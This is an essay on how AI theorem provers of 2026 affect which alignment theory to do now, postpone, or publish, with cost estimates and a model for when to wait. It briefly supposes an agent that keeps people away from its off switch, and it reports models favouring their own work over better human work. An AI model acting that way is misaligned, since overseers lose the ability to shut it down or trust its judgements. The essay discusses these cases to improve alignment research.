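# How AI-automated mathematics changes priorities for alignment-relevant theory

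## Two claims about AI provers and alignment theory

Alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual work that aims to explain or guarantee that AI systems do what people intend. It is a small field next to a larger experimental one, in which researchers train models, test them for bad behaviour and change the training when they find some. Theorists work on questions that testing alone cannot settle, such as whether a model that has behaved well on every input tried so far will behave well on the next one, or whether a person can reward the right answer to a question that is too hard for them. They use tools from probability, learning theory, game theory, complexity theory and logic. The subject is now taught at graduate level. Roth's *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment* lists topics for an autumn 2026 course, ranging from Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting to debates between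 AI systems.

An AI prover is an AI system that finds proofs, either in ordinary mathematical prose or in a formal language that a computer can check. These systems reached the research frontier in 2026. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) recounts that on 20 November, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis and wrote the proof in the formal language Lean. People deciding which alignment theory to do, fund, postpone or publish now hear two claims. The first is that the theory can wait, because machines will soon do it for less money. The second is that no harmless theory is left to do, because anything formal can help train a stronger model.

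### Five programmes

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, look for formal mechanistic explanations of neural networks, which explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. In singular learning theory, researchers study the geometry of a network's possible parameter settings. Lecture abstracts from the University of Sydney set out the hypothesis behind this work, that the geometry reflects the algorithm inside the network. Complexity theorists who work on debate ask when a weak judge can get honest answers from two stronger AI systems by making them argue against each other. Researchers in agent foundations try to express mathematically the notions that informal arguments about powerful AI take for granted, such as agency, optimisation and rational decision. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims at a single mathematical theory of human and AI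 agents in which "this AI is aligned with that person" has an exact meaning.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* gives an example of what a result looks like. It estimates the average output, over random inputs, of a multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network, with random weights and *n* units in each layer. The obvious method is sampling, which runs the network on about 1/ε² inputs and takes the mean. This gives an error of around ε and takes time proportional to *n*²/ε². The paper's method computes an estimate from the weights without running the network, and for a fixed depth it reaches the same error in time proportional to *n*/ε². On networks with four hidden layers of width 256, it sometimes matched sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

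The method matters for rare events, because sampling *N* inputs reveals almost nothing about behaviour that occurs less often than once in *N*, such as a model betraying its users once in a billion conversations. Much work remains. The method depends on the weights being random, so it does not yet work on trained networks, and ARC describes the result as part of the base case of an induction whose inductive step is much harder.

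Debate theorems depend on conditions too. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that a proof about a game's equilibrium protects nobody unless training gets close to that equilibrium. Some debate protocols also guarantee honesty in all but a fraction ε of cases, which helps little where a single error could do great harm.

### Capability-light mathematics and the old rule of thumb

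Much safety research has dual use, meaning that it makes AI both safer and more capable. For example, a technique that gets a model to follow instructions reliably also gives its developer a better product. Some theorists therefore preferred capability-light mathematics, which they expected to help alignment while adding little to the power of AI systems. Recent progress in AI has come mostly from data, computing power and experiment, so a theorem about, say, what it means for an agent to accept being switched off seemed unlikely to help anyone build a stronger model.

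The boundary was never sharp, since work on search, planning and decision theory has long fed into AI systems, and a proof about the limits of a planning routine may also suggest how to write a better one. But most people in the field could agree that agent foundations research was less harmful than, for instance, a new way of training models to use tools.

The case against such work was mostly about time. *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, a post from December 2024, attributes to the AI safety community the rule of thumb that theory is promising if advanced AI is far off and much less relevant if it is close. A programme that needs twenty years of human effort is worth nothing if advanced AI arrives in five, so its value depends on how likely longer timelines are. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives the general form of this calculation, which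 weights each scenario by its probability and by how much a given strategy would achieve in it.

Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, disputed the rule by denying that humans have to finish the research themselves. Even a hopelessly incomplete agenda can serve as instructions for AIs doing research a few years from now, and without such agendas people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to study. This seems right, but it leaves open how much value such research keeps under short timelines. Charbel-Raphaël, commenting on the post, estimated that it would still be about ten times less useful, because deep theory takes time from work on existing systems or on policy, and because a flawed half-theory might entrench its own mistakes.

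*Second Chance* offers a different reply, which bears more directly on AI provers. AI abilities improve at different rates, and formal proof is unusually easy to train for, so theory might be the first part of alignment to benefit from AI. The post gave theorists two or three months to prepare. This forecast was right in direction, but it was too early by well over a year if one analyst's experience is a fair measure. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) writes that putting research mathematics into Lean went from possible to easy in the six months before October 2026.

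### What a Lean proof guarantees

Lean is a programming language and proof checker in which a small trusted program, the kernel, verifies every step of a proof. Here is a complete theorem:

```
theorem swap_pair (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun pair => ⟨pair.right, pair.left⟩
```

The top line names the theorem and states that, for any propositions *A* and *B*, if *A* and *B* both hold, then *B* and *A* both hold. The bottom line is the proof. In Lean, a proof of "*A* and *B*" is a pair containing a proof of *A* and then a proof of *B*. A proof of an "if … then" statement is a function, so the bottom line gives a function that takes the pair and swaps its two parts. If the function returned the pair unswapped, Lean would reject it.

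Research proofs run to thousands of lines or more, and nobody writes every line by hand. People use tactics, which are small programs that search for proof steps, and increasingly AI provers. Neither has to be reliable, because the kernel must be able to check the final proof. The Lean reference manual explains that a bug in a tactic therefore does not threaten overall soundness.

The kernel establishes that the theorem follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. If those are bad, the guarantee is worth little. In a two-line example from the Lean manual, an axiom declares a false statement true, and Lean then accepts a proof that 2 = 5. This is easy to catch, because a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and only three belong to Lean's standard logic. The manual's chapter on validating proofs groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs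 with possibly malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends a stricter check in which a person writes the theorem statement in a trusted file, and a separate tool that the suspect code cannot affect confirms that the proof proves exactly that statement.

No tool can confirm that a formal statement means what its author intended. A 2026 university lecture, *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, identifies this as the one thing a proof assistant cannot guarantee. The difference between what a formal statement means and what its author intended or needed is called the specification gap, and it arises easily. Suppose a researcher defines an agent as "corrigible" if it halts in every situation where someone has pressed its off switch, and an AI prover then shows that a certain training method always produces corrigible agents. The proof may be flawless, and Lean would then accept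 it because nothing in the file is false. But an agent that stops people from ever reaching its off switch also fits the definition, since nobody ever presses the switch.

Formalisation means rewriting definitions, statements and proofs in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check them. People who formalise number theory start from definitions that mathematicians have tested against one another for generations. Alignment theorists have no such definitions of "agent", "honest" or "intends", and finding good ones is a large part of their work.

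### How a proof checker becomes a teacher

The same check can also drive training, by a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *ReSyn* (2026) describes training on questions that are each paired with an automatic verifier. The model makes several attempts at each question, and the verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. An update to the model's parameters then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. For a sum, the verifier compares the final answer with a known one; for a program, it runs a test suite; for formal mathematics, it can be Lean. The older method of training from human feedback instead uses a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes verifiable rewards as the dominant approach to the later training of reasoning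 models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in many steps before answering. The method doesn't require a known proof, so it can use formal statements of unsolved problems, but a model learns almost nothing from a question on which every attempt fails.

### The two claims

The waiting claim is that capability-light alignment theory can be left until later, because AI provers will make it less work. This extends older advice from Nikola Jurkovic, who suggested in a comment on Nesov's post that engineering-heavy projects be delayed until engineering takes little effort compared with other work. The same advice might now apply to proving theorems. The waiting claim assumes both that the work will shrink and that nothing important depends on having the result sooner, but people tend to argue for only one of these.

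There is good evidence that AI reduces the effort theoretical work takes when that work consists of proving. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who include leading figures in the Lean community, call AI remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally. Alignment groups are already using AI for this. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that the research organisation Resolution had AI agents formalise a theorem that its work on singular learning theory needs. The evidence is less clear for other theoretical work. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate by experiment or by formal methods, and neither method is well suited to evaluating a proposed definition of "honest".

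Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, written on rejoining ARC as its executive director, expects AI to help a good deal later on, but not enough "to make our preparation irrelevant". If current alignment methods fail, Christiano expects people to have months or years to replace them, in chaotic conditions and with AI systems that may still be poor at conceptual work. The founders of Resolution go further and believe that theory is what makes more automation possible, since a proof helps people choose which lines of automated research to pursue.

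The training-signal claim is that there is no longer a distinction between capability-light mathematics and the rest, because every formal result is training signal, meaning information used in training to make some of a model's outputs more likely. In its weak form the claim is hard to deny, since any theorem statement in Lean can serve as an exercise. But "capability-light" always meant *adding little*, and one more exercise may add very little to a collection that is already large. The distinction disappears only if training on the result makes models noticeably better at tasks that matter than they would otherwise have been. Whether it does is an empirical question about how much models improve and how far the improvement transfers to tasks they did not train on.

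If the strong form of the training-signal claim is true, no capability-light mathematics exists, and the waiting claim's advice applies to nothing. The waiting claim should therefore cover the theory that people have regarded as capability-light, whatever its real effects turn out to be. The two claims can then be true or false in any combination.

A theorist might have forty conjectured lemmas about debate, all stated in Lean and none proved. If the waiting claim and the training-signal claim are both true, a later prover will settle the lemmas at much lower cost, nobody needs them before then, and a developer who trained on them would get a better reasoning model. The theorist should then put off the proofs and keep the file private. If only the waiting claim is true, because forty problems would add very little to the collection a developer already has, the proofs can still wait, but the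 theorist may as well put the file online so that anyone can run a prover on it.

If a laboratory is instead about to choose between two ways of training models by debate, and the lemmas are relevant to that choice, the waiting claim is false, however easy proofs become next year. If the training-signal claim is true, the theorist should prove the lemmas now, tell the laboratory what they imply and hold back the formal version. If the training-signal claim is also false, the theorist should prove the lemmas now and publish everything.

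The claims do share a cause. Developers could train strong provers largely because automatic checking takes little compute, and the same checking turns a formal statement into an exercise. So evidence that provers are improving quickly tends to make both claims sound more plausible, even though neither follows from the other.

Whether to do a piece of theory now or postpone it depends mainly on the waiting claim. The decision to publish or withhold it depends mainly on the training-signal claim and on what the theorem would teach AI developers. Both claims matter for preparation, but the waiting claim favors it and the training-signal claim counts against it. *Second Chance* urged theorists to agree on formal definitions and to write problem banks, which are lists of precisely stated questions for an AI prover, with 100 to 1,000 questions per researcher. This preparation makes it safe to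 postpone the proving, but each question is also material that a developer needs for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

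## What AI provers have made cheaper, and what they have not

The waiting claim depends on the assumption that AI provers will reduce the work in alignment theory. They have already reduced the work of proving theorems, mostly in 2026.

### The results of 2026

In February, a group of mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, which gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions with AI models. They chose questions unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, the models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an unreleased model's attempts at all ten, and the company judged at least five likely to be correct. It could not be certain because the proofs were in ordinary prose, which experts in each field had to check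 by hand.

Google DeepMind's entry, Aletheia, was among the best. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) explains that it uses a language model in three roles. A generator drafts a proof, a verifier looks for mistakes and a reviser repairs them, and the cycle repeats until the verifier approves or the attempts run out. DeepMind also ran Aletheia on 700 open problems from a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it solved four of them on its own. Most of the problems it solved turned out to be elementary, and one was almost the same as a question in a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. Feng and colleagues rated none of Aletheia's results a major advance.

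By the autumn, AI provers were solving much harder problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether smooth motion in three dimensions could break down. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can. In the proof, a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, reaches unlimited speeds in a finite time. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, though credit is disputed. A weaker model then took 17 hours to write and check a Lean version.

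On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), an analysis published four days later, counts claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and claimed solutions to special cases of another 27%. Almost all of the results came from a single agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). On 18 October, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that the company had a Lean version the next day. The same article covers the refutation of a standard assumption about which computing problems are hard.

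*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) provides the best overall measure. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025.

Counterexamples seem to be a minority of AI provers' results. If provers mostly found counterexamples, they would be much less useful for alignment, because a counterexample needs only one object with the right properties, while alignment theorists usually want a guarantee that covers every case. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 78 out of 372, in the October release.

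### What a proof costs

AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of one. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, puts the cost of the tokens needed to find ten new results at roughly $2,000. This seems to be a total, or $200 per result, but Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, took it to mean up to $2,000 for each. Willison also pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without solving.

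The October release comes with enough information to include failed attempts in the cost per result. Leech and colleagues estimate that the average result took three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. They also report that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results. That is nearly eleven attempts per result, so if a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000. If only the full solutions count, the range becomes $1,700 to $17,000. The high end is about a few months of a junior researcher's pay, and the low end is less than the cost of many conference trips.

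Navier–Stokes was far more expensive. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The company's agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried that week, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) priced the full 300 billion at $15 million, using the public rates for GPT-6 Astra, the weaker model that did the Lean work. At those rates, Navier–Stokes would have cost about $6.5 million. The cost of running the internal model is not public.

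So the computation needed for a proof can vary by a factor of a thousand or more, and it is hard to predict. OpenAI had included the related Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, in a set of supposedly easier problems. Nearly 100 agents settled a version of the Euler problem in about 50 hours, which surprised the researchers and persuaded them to move agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. A theorist with a hard lemma about debate can't tell beforehand whether proving it will take one agent an afternoon or thousands of agents a week.

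The computing power needed for proofs of a given difficulty is falling, which helps the case for waiting. Feng and colleagues report that the January 2026 version of the model behind Aletheia needed about a hundredth of the computing power that the July 2025 version needed to do equally well on olympiad-level proofs. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who called the method "very expensive" but added that the costs of running AI tend to drop as companies become more efficient.

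### Formalisation and software verification

Formalisation has also become fast. It took 17 hours for Navier–Stokes and one day for local smoothing, whereas people used to spend months or years formalising a major proof. OpenAI gives no price for the Lean versions of its Navier–Stokes proof or of the ten August results, so the available figures are for hours per proof rather than dollars per page.

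Many results still lack a complete formal proof. Leech and colleagues found complete formal proofs for 42% of the problems in the October release. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for frontier mathematics. They also wrote that nobody had yet confirmed the formal statements matched the original problems.

This confirmation is easy in some cases. One of the October papers shows that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a certain region. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, so there is little room for error. In other cases the checked theorem covers less than the paper does. In December, OpenAI posted six papers about spaces with the topology of a four-dimensional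 sphere but a different smooth structure from the standard one. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, while the papers claim there are infinitely many.

The gain seems even larger in software verification, which means proving that a program meets a specification. The usual comparison is seL4, a small operating system kernel that took 20 person-years to verify. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

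Dividing one figure by the other would be misleading because the two projects did different work. The seL4 team proved that the kernel's code matches a detailed specification, and part of the 20 person-years went into building tools. The proofs for the 123 libraries concern narrower properties. One, for example, shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A program can have this property and still compute the wrong answer. A fair comparison would need Claude to verify something like the whole of seL4, or the seL4 team to verify memory safety for a library of similar size.

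The project shows how much easier the work is when the specification already exists. Programmers agree on what a memory error is, so Anthropic and Theorem could ask for much the same thing each time. Nobody could do this for honesty, because each theorist would want a different theorem.

### Five jobs in a theory programme

A theory programme involves five jobs: finding a concept, defining it, stating a conjecture about it, proving the conjecture, and connecting the theorem to real systems. In the Alignment Research Center's work on random networks, the concept is estimating a network's behaviour from its weights. The definitions specify what counts as an estimate and how to measure its error and running time. The conjecture is that such an estimate can take less computation than sampling, and a proof establishes this for some class of networks. Connecting the theorem to real systems means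 extending the method to trained networks.

Nearly all the famous results of 2026 belong to the proving stage, when the problem has already been stated. The Clay Mathematics Institute wrote down the Navier–Stokes problem in 2000 in four versions, two asking for a proof and two for a disproof, and OpenAI gave different versions to different groups of agents. Christopher Sogge stated the local smoothing conjecture in 1991. Anderson (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* that a user should need to provide only a link to the statement of an open problem, and perhaps a few words of encouragement. The count of 32 in 100 also covers only problems that had already been stated, because a problem had to appear in many papers to be listed.

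OpenAI's researchers also guided the Navier–Stokes search by deciding which problem looked most promising, encouraging groups of agents to try different approaches, and using another AI tool to pass the best ideas from one group to the rest. But this guidance was about how to reach a fixed goal, and by October the company was getting most of its results without it.

Some evidence suggests that AI helps mathematicians state conjectures. Quanta Magazine describes five mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that writes programs and gradually improves them, to study how large a certain measure of complexity can get for sets of permutations (orderings of a list). When the number of items was a power of two, the winning program was about five lines long. The mathematicians studied it and found that the sets formed higher-dimensional cubes, a structure nobody had asked the system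 to look for. Separately, Ravi Vakil and colleagues asked an AI system to prove a simple case, and its argument suggested to them how a much more general theorem should work. In both cases a person noticed what was interesting, and the AI made that much easier.

AI provers can also invent definitions as part of a proof, such as the new auxiliary equation that the local smoothing proof depends on. An auxiliary equation is good if it helps prove the theorem, which Lean can check. But a definition of "honest" has to match something outside the proof, namely what people need from an AI system when they rely on its answers. A bad definition may even be easier to prove theorems about than a good one, so a prover that searched for definitions with easy proofs could choose a bad one.

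How much effort the definitions take depends on the subject. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) gives an example from pure mathematics, a theorem that Bessis counts as a personal second best. It was surprisingly easy to prove and took only a few pages once the preliminaries were right, so an AI prover would have saved very little work on a theorem like this. Anderson's list of what mathematicians do all day also includes working through examples, guessing at lemmas, finding out why they are wrong and looking for the right definitions.

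The 2026 results do even less to connect theorems to real systems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical implications of the October results, although one of them is a slightly faster method for the Fourier transform, which engineers use constantly. Aaronson does not think this counts against the results, because some of the new ideas would find practical uses if mathematicians came to understand them all, as earlier mathematical ideas have.

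That understanding takes time, and the backlog grows as proofs become easier to produce. Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argues that a proof becomes part of mathematics through a social process in which people criticise it, absorb it and pass it on, and that hundreds of unread manuscripts will overwhelm their limited attention. Lipton goes too far in calling the results dead artefacts, since a theorist can learn from a checked proof that a line of work is sound before anyone has read it closely. But the point about attention applies to any result people need to use. An engineer applying a theorem about debate needs to know which of its assumptions matter in practice, which is hard to see in a Lean file of ten thousand lines.

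### How much faster the whole programme becomes

Suppose that proving takes a share *p* of a programme's time, and that AI makes proving *s* times faster. The other jobs still take 1 − *p* of the old total, and proving now takes *p*/*s*. The whole programme therefore runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate a program's overall speed-up when only part of it runs faster. If *s* is 50 and *p* is 0.3, the programme takes 0.7 + 0.006 = 0.706 of its former time, a speed-up of about 1.4. If *p* is 0.9, it takes 0.1 + 0.018 = 0.118, a speed-up of about 8.5.

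| Share of time spent proving (*p*) | Speed-up if proving is 10 times faster | Speed-up if proving is 50 times faster | Speed-up if proving takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |

The value of 50 is a plausible guess. Geordie Williamson, one of the mathematicians in the permutation project, told Quanta Magazine that an experiment now takes 20 minutes when two years earlier it would have taken two weeks. Counting only working hours, that is about 240 times faster, although he added that most such experiments come to nothing.

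For most programmes, the prover's exact speed hardly matters. When *p* is 0.3, a prover that worked instantly would give almost the same speed-up as one that is 10 times faster than a person. Someone deciding whether to postpone a programme should therefore put more effort into finding out how its researchers spend their working time than into following the latest proof records.

Easier proofs change which projects people attempt. A theorist who would have dropped an approach because it needed forty difficult lemmas may now pursue it. The formula assumes that researchers do the same work as before, only faster, so the speed-up factor does not capture the value of a project that would otherwise never have happened.

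Automation may also create new work. If *p* is 0.9 and *s* is 50, but reading and understanding the machine's proofs takes a tenth of the programme's original time, the programme takes 0.218 of that time in total. The speed-up falls from 8.5 to 4.6.

### The dispute over the share

Alignment researchers disagree about how large *p* is. Kaarel Hänni, who has worked on alignment schemes based on verification, thinks it is small. Hänni argues that for almost any scientific or philosophical problem, most of the work is turning it into a well-defined mathematical problem, and that nobody has a systematic method for doing this. Few precise mathematical problems would excite economists or physicists if solved, and Hänni thinks essentially none would help much with the risks from advanced AI. If Hänni is right, *p* is below a half, so even a perfect prover would not double the speed of the work.

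Yudhister Kumar wants people to build tools and institutions that can turn large amounts of computing power into mathematics useful for safety. He argues that proofs are useful long before a problem has a complete formal statement. With such tools, game theorists could work out the equilibria of almost any game they wrote down, string theorists could test sets of axioms with far less effort, and analytic moral philosophers could quickly work out what their theories imply. People would still have to decide what the answers mean, but they would reach that stage sooner.

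On Kumar's view, AI would also reduce some of the time that Hänni counts outside *p*. Suppose again that *p* is 0.3 and *s* is 50, and that half of the remaining time is spent working out what candidate definitions imply. If AI makes that work ten times faster, the programme takes 0.35 + 0.035 + 0.006 = 0.391 of its former time. The speed-up rises from about 1.4 to about 2.6, which is still modest.

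The off-switch definition of "corrigible" from the previous section shows how this could work. Before proving anything about training methods, a researcher could ask an AI prover whether an agent can meet the definition and still keep people away from the switch. The prover would quickly build an example, showing that the definition needs work. Without the prover, the researcher might find the flaw only after months of work on theorems that rely on the definition.

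The same example also supports Hänni. To ask the question, the researcher had to suspect that keeping people away from the switch might be a problem, then state that suspicion formally. An AI prover can check a definition against every worry the researcher states, but most of the danger comes from problems nobody has thought of. Researchers can get some protection by asking for the strangest agents that satisfy a definition and looking through them, but this also takes human time and judgement.

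Kumar accepts that the answer differs from problem to problem. Working out how a neural network divides into circuits, which are parts that each do a recognisable job, seems fairly close to having a good formal statement. Whether minds would reliably converge on good values is so far from having one that Kumar doubts formalising it would help at present. Another researcher objected that alignment needs better concepts more than it needs proof-based guarantees. Kumar agreed, but still expected that making proofs easier to produce would speed up the search for concepts.

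This position seems the most plausible, and it implies that *p* varies across alignment theory. In the complexity theory of debate, researchers have already defined the games and the players' computing power, so proof may be a large share of the remaining work. Agent foundations researchers are still arguing about what an agent is. The same AI prover might make a debate project several times faster but barely speed up an agent foundations project.

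### Reports from theorists and tests of research judgement

Early attempts to use AI for alignment theory went badly. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (Demski, 2025) describes what happened when Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, gave language models technical problems. The answers looked plausible at first, but on close reading one of the steps assumed what the answer was meant to prove. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled Demski for a while. Proofs from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, took even longer to see through, so the better model wasted more of Demski's time.

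These models are now about two years old, and formalisation resolves much of the complaint. Demski suggested in a footnote asking the model for a machine-checkable version of the proof and counting it as a failure if the model could not produce one. In early 2025 this would have ruled out most research-level answers, but by late 2026 it had become a reasonable demand.

But formalisation does not prevent circular definitions. Suppose a theorist asks for a proof that every aligned agent is safe, and the model writes a definition of "aligned" that includes being safe. The theorem then follows in one line, and Lean accepts it. The theorist has to find the problem by reading the definition, as Demski had to find it by reading the proof. Definitions are usually much shorter than proofs, so this is still an improvement.

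More recent reports on agent foundations are mixed at best. In an answer to *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a question posted online in 2026, a researcher who works with David Lorell wrote that they tried to give a language model some of their work about once a day. The researcher found the models most useful for finding known facts, and sometimes able to combine a few of these into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. The models were "almost always useless" for anything new, but they had made the pair's coding much faster. A later reply described the newer models Fable and Sol as better at what earlier models already did fairly well, but did not assess them on original theory.

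These reports come from a few people who used publicly available models. OpenAI got its October results from a stronger internal model, and someone who used it on agent foundations for a month might report something different. But a better prover would mainly help with the dense proofs, which the public models could already complete some of the time, and these researchers needed help with new concepts.

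In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a broader test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score almost the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

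Epoch AI mostly studies trends in AI, so its tasks don't directly test mathematical theory. But they resemble the parts of theory that no proof checker can grade, such as deciding which question matters or whether an idea is worth developing.

Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. If a theorist asked a model to choose among twenty definitions of "honest", some written by colleagues and some by the model, it might favour its own. The theorist would therefore still have to compare the definitions by hand, although Lean could check what follows from each one.

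## Deciding what to do now and what to leave for later

With AI provers, proofs take much less effort than they used to, but finding and defining concepts takes almost as much as before. Whether to start a piece of theory now or later therefore depends on how fast the effort it requires is falling and how soon the result would come too late to use. A short calculation shows how to weigh the two.

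### A rule for waiting

Suppose a piece of work is worth *V* once finished and would cost *c*₀ today, in the same units, such as dollars. If the cost falls at a steady rate *g*, then after *t* years it is

*c*(*t*) = *c*₀ exp(−*gt*).

The work can also lose its value while the theorist waits. A laboratory may settle on a training method before the relevant theorem exists, or AI systems may become too powerful for anyone to act on it. If this happens at rate *h* per year, the chance that the work is still useful after *t* years is exp(−*ht*). A theorist who waits *t* years, and then does the work only if it still matters, has an expected gain of

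exp(−*ht*) (*V* − *c*(*t*)).

The derivative of this with respect to *t* is exp(−*ht*) [(*g* + *h*) *c*(*t*) − *hV*]. Waiting longer raises the expected gain while the derivative is positive, which means while

*c*(*t*)/*V* > *h*/(*g* + *h*).

A theorist who waits a little longer saves money at the rate *gc* and loses the remaining gain, *V* − *c*, at the rate *h*. The theorist should start when the loss grows to equal the saving, or at once if the cost is already below the threshold.

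As an illustration, let *h* be 0.3, which gives a 26% chance that the work comes too late within the first year, and let the cost today be half of *V*. For proving, suppose costs fall tenfold a year, so that *g* is about 2.3. The threshold is then about 0.12, and the best wait is about 7.6 months. Waiting that long raises the expected gain to 0.73*V*, from 0.5*V* for starting at once. Waiting two years would give only 0.55*V*.

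Suppose *g* is 0.1 for finding concepts, so costs fall by about 10% a year. The cost is already below the threshold of 0.75, so the work should start now. Waiting 7.6 months would reduce the expected gain from 0.5*V* to 0.44*V*.

Nobody knows *h*, but one contributor to the forum discussion *Broad Timelines* gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. If full automation were the only event that could make theory come too late, *h* would be about 0.13. The true figure is probably higher, because a laboratory can make an irreversible choice long before AI research is fully automated.

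| How fast the cost falls | Best wait if *h* = 0.3 | Best wait if *h* = 0.13 |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% a year (*g* = 0.1) | None | None |
| Tenfold a year (*g* = 2.3) | 7.6 months | 11.7 months |
| A hundredfold in six months (*g* = 9.2) | 3.6 months | 4.7 months |

The bottom row uses the fall in computing power that Feng and colleagues reported for olympiad-level proofs. It gives a shorter wait than the row above because most of the saving arrives sooner. With *h* at 0.3 and the cost at half of *V*, no value of *g* makes the best wait longer than about nine months. On these numbers, very rapid progress in provers is not in itself a good reason to leave proofs for years, though people who expect it sometimes treat it as one. A wait of years makes sense only for proofs that are far too expensive today. If a proof would now cost a hundred times what it is worth, and costs fall tenfold a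 year, the best wait is about three years.

Many proofs may already have passed the threshold. Each result in OpenAI's October release cost roughly $1,100 to $11,000, including failed attempts. If a lemma about debate is worth $100,000 to a research programme, a proof at those prices costs about 1% to 11% of the lemma's value, and the theorist should get it now. The advice to wait was better for such lemmas in 2025, when provers could not prove them at any reasonable price.

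*V* may also depend on when advanced AI arrives. The same contributor to *Broad Timelines* thinks safety work achieves more if advanced AI arrives soon, partly because those scenarios are riskier and partly because planning is easier when the world has changed less. Forethought does not find this obvious. If the contributor is right, a theorist should give early deadlines extra weight, which has the same effect as raising *h*.

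### Sequence, skill and access

The rule treats each piece of work as independent, but nobody can prove a conjecture before someone has stated it. Suppose that finding and defining a concept takes two years, however much money is available, and that the proof takes a few weeks. If the theorist starts on the concept today, provers will have two years to improve before anyone needs them, so the theorist gets the benefit of waiting without delaying anything. Putting off the concept by 7.6 months delays the theorem by just as long. With *h* at 0.3, that delay lowers the chance that the theorem will still be useful from 55% to 45%.

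More AI workers may not shorten those two years by much. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano expects that even very competent AI systems will have trouble dividing up a project that must be finished very quickly. A commenter on Nesov's post points out that good early direction matters most if AI increases the number of researchers faster than it speeds up each one. Many agents can try different lemmas at once, but only after someone has found the definition those lemmas depend on.

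Judgement also takes years to build. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow describes reading an early manuscript of Johan Håstad's switching lemma, a result about simple circuits, as a graduate student in 1985. He spent many hours checking every step, but had nothing to offer when his adviser asked for the intuition. He really understood the lemma only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it. A theorist who leaves a subject alone until machines can prove its theorems will be in the position Fortnow was in as a student, with a correct proof and no sense of what it is good for.

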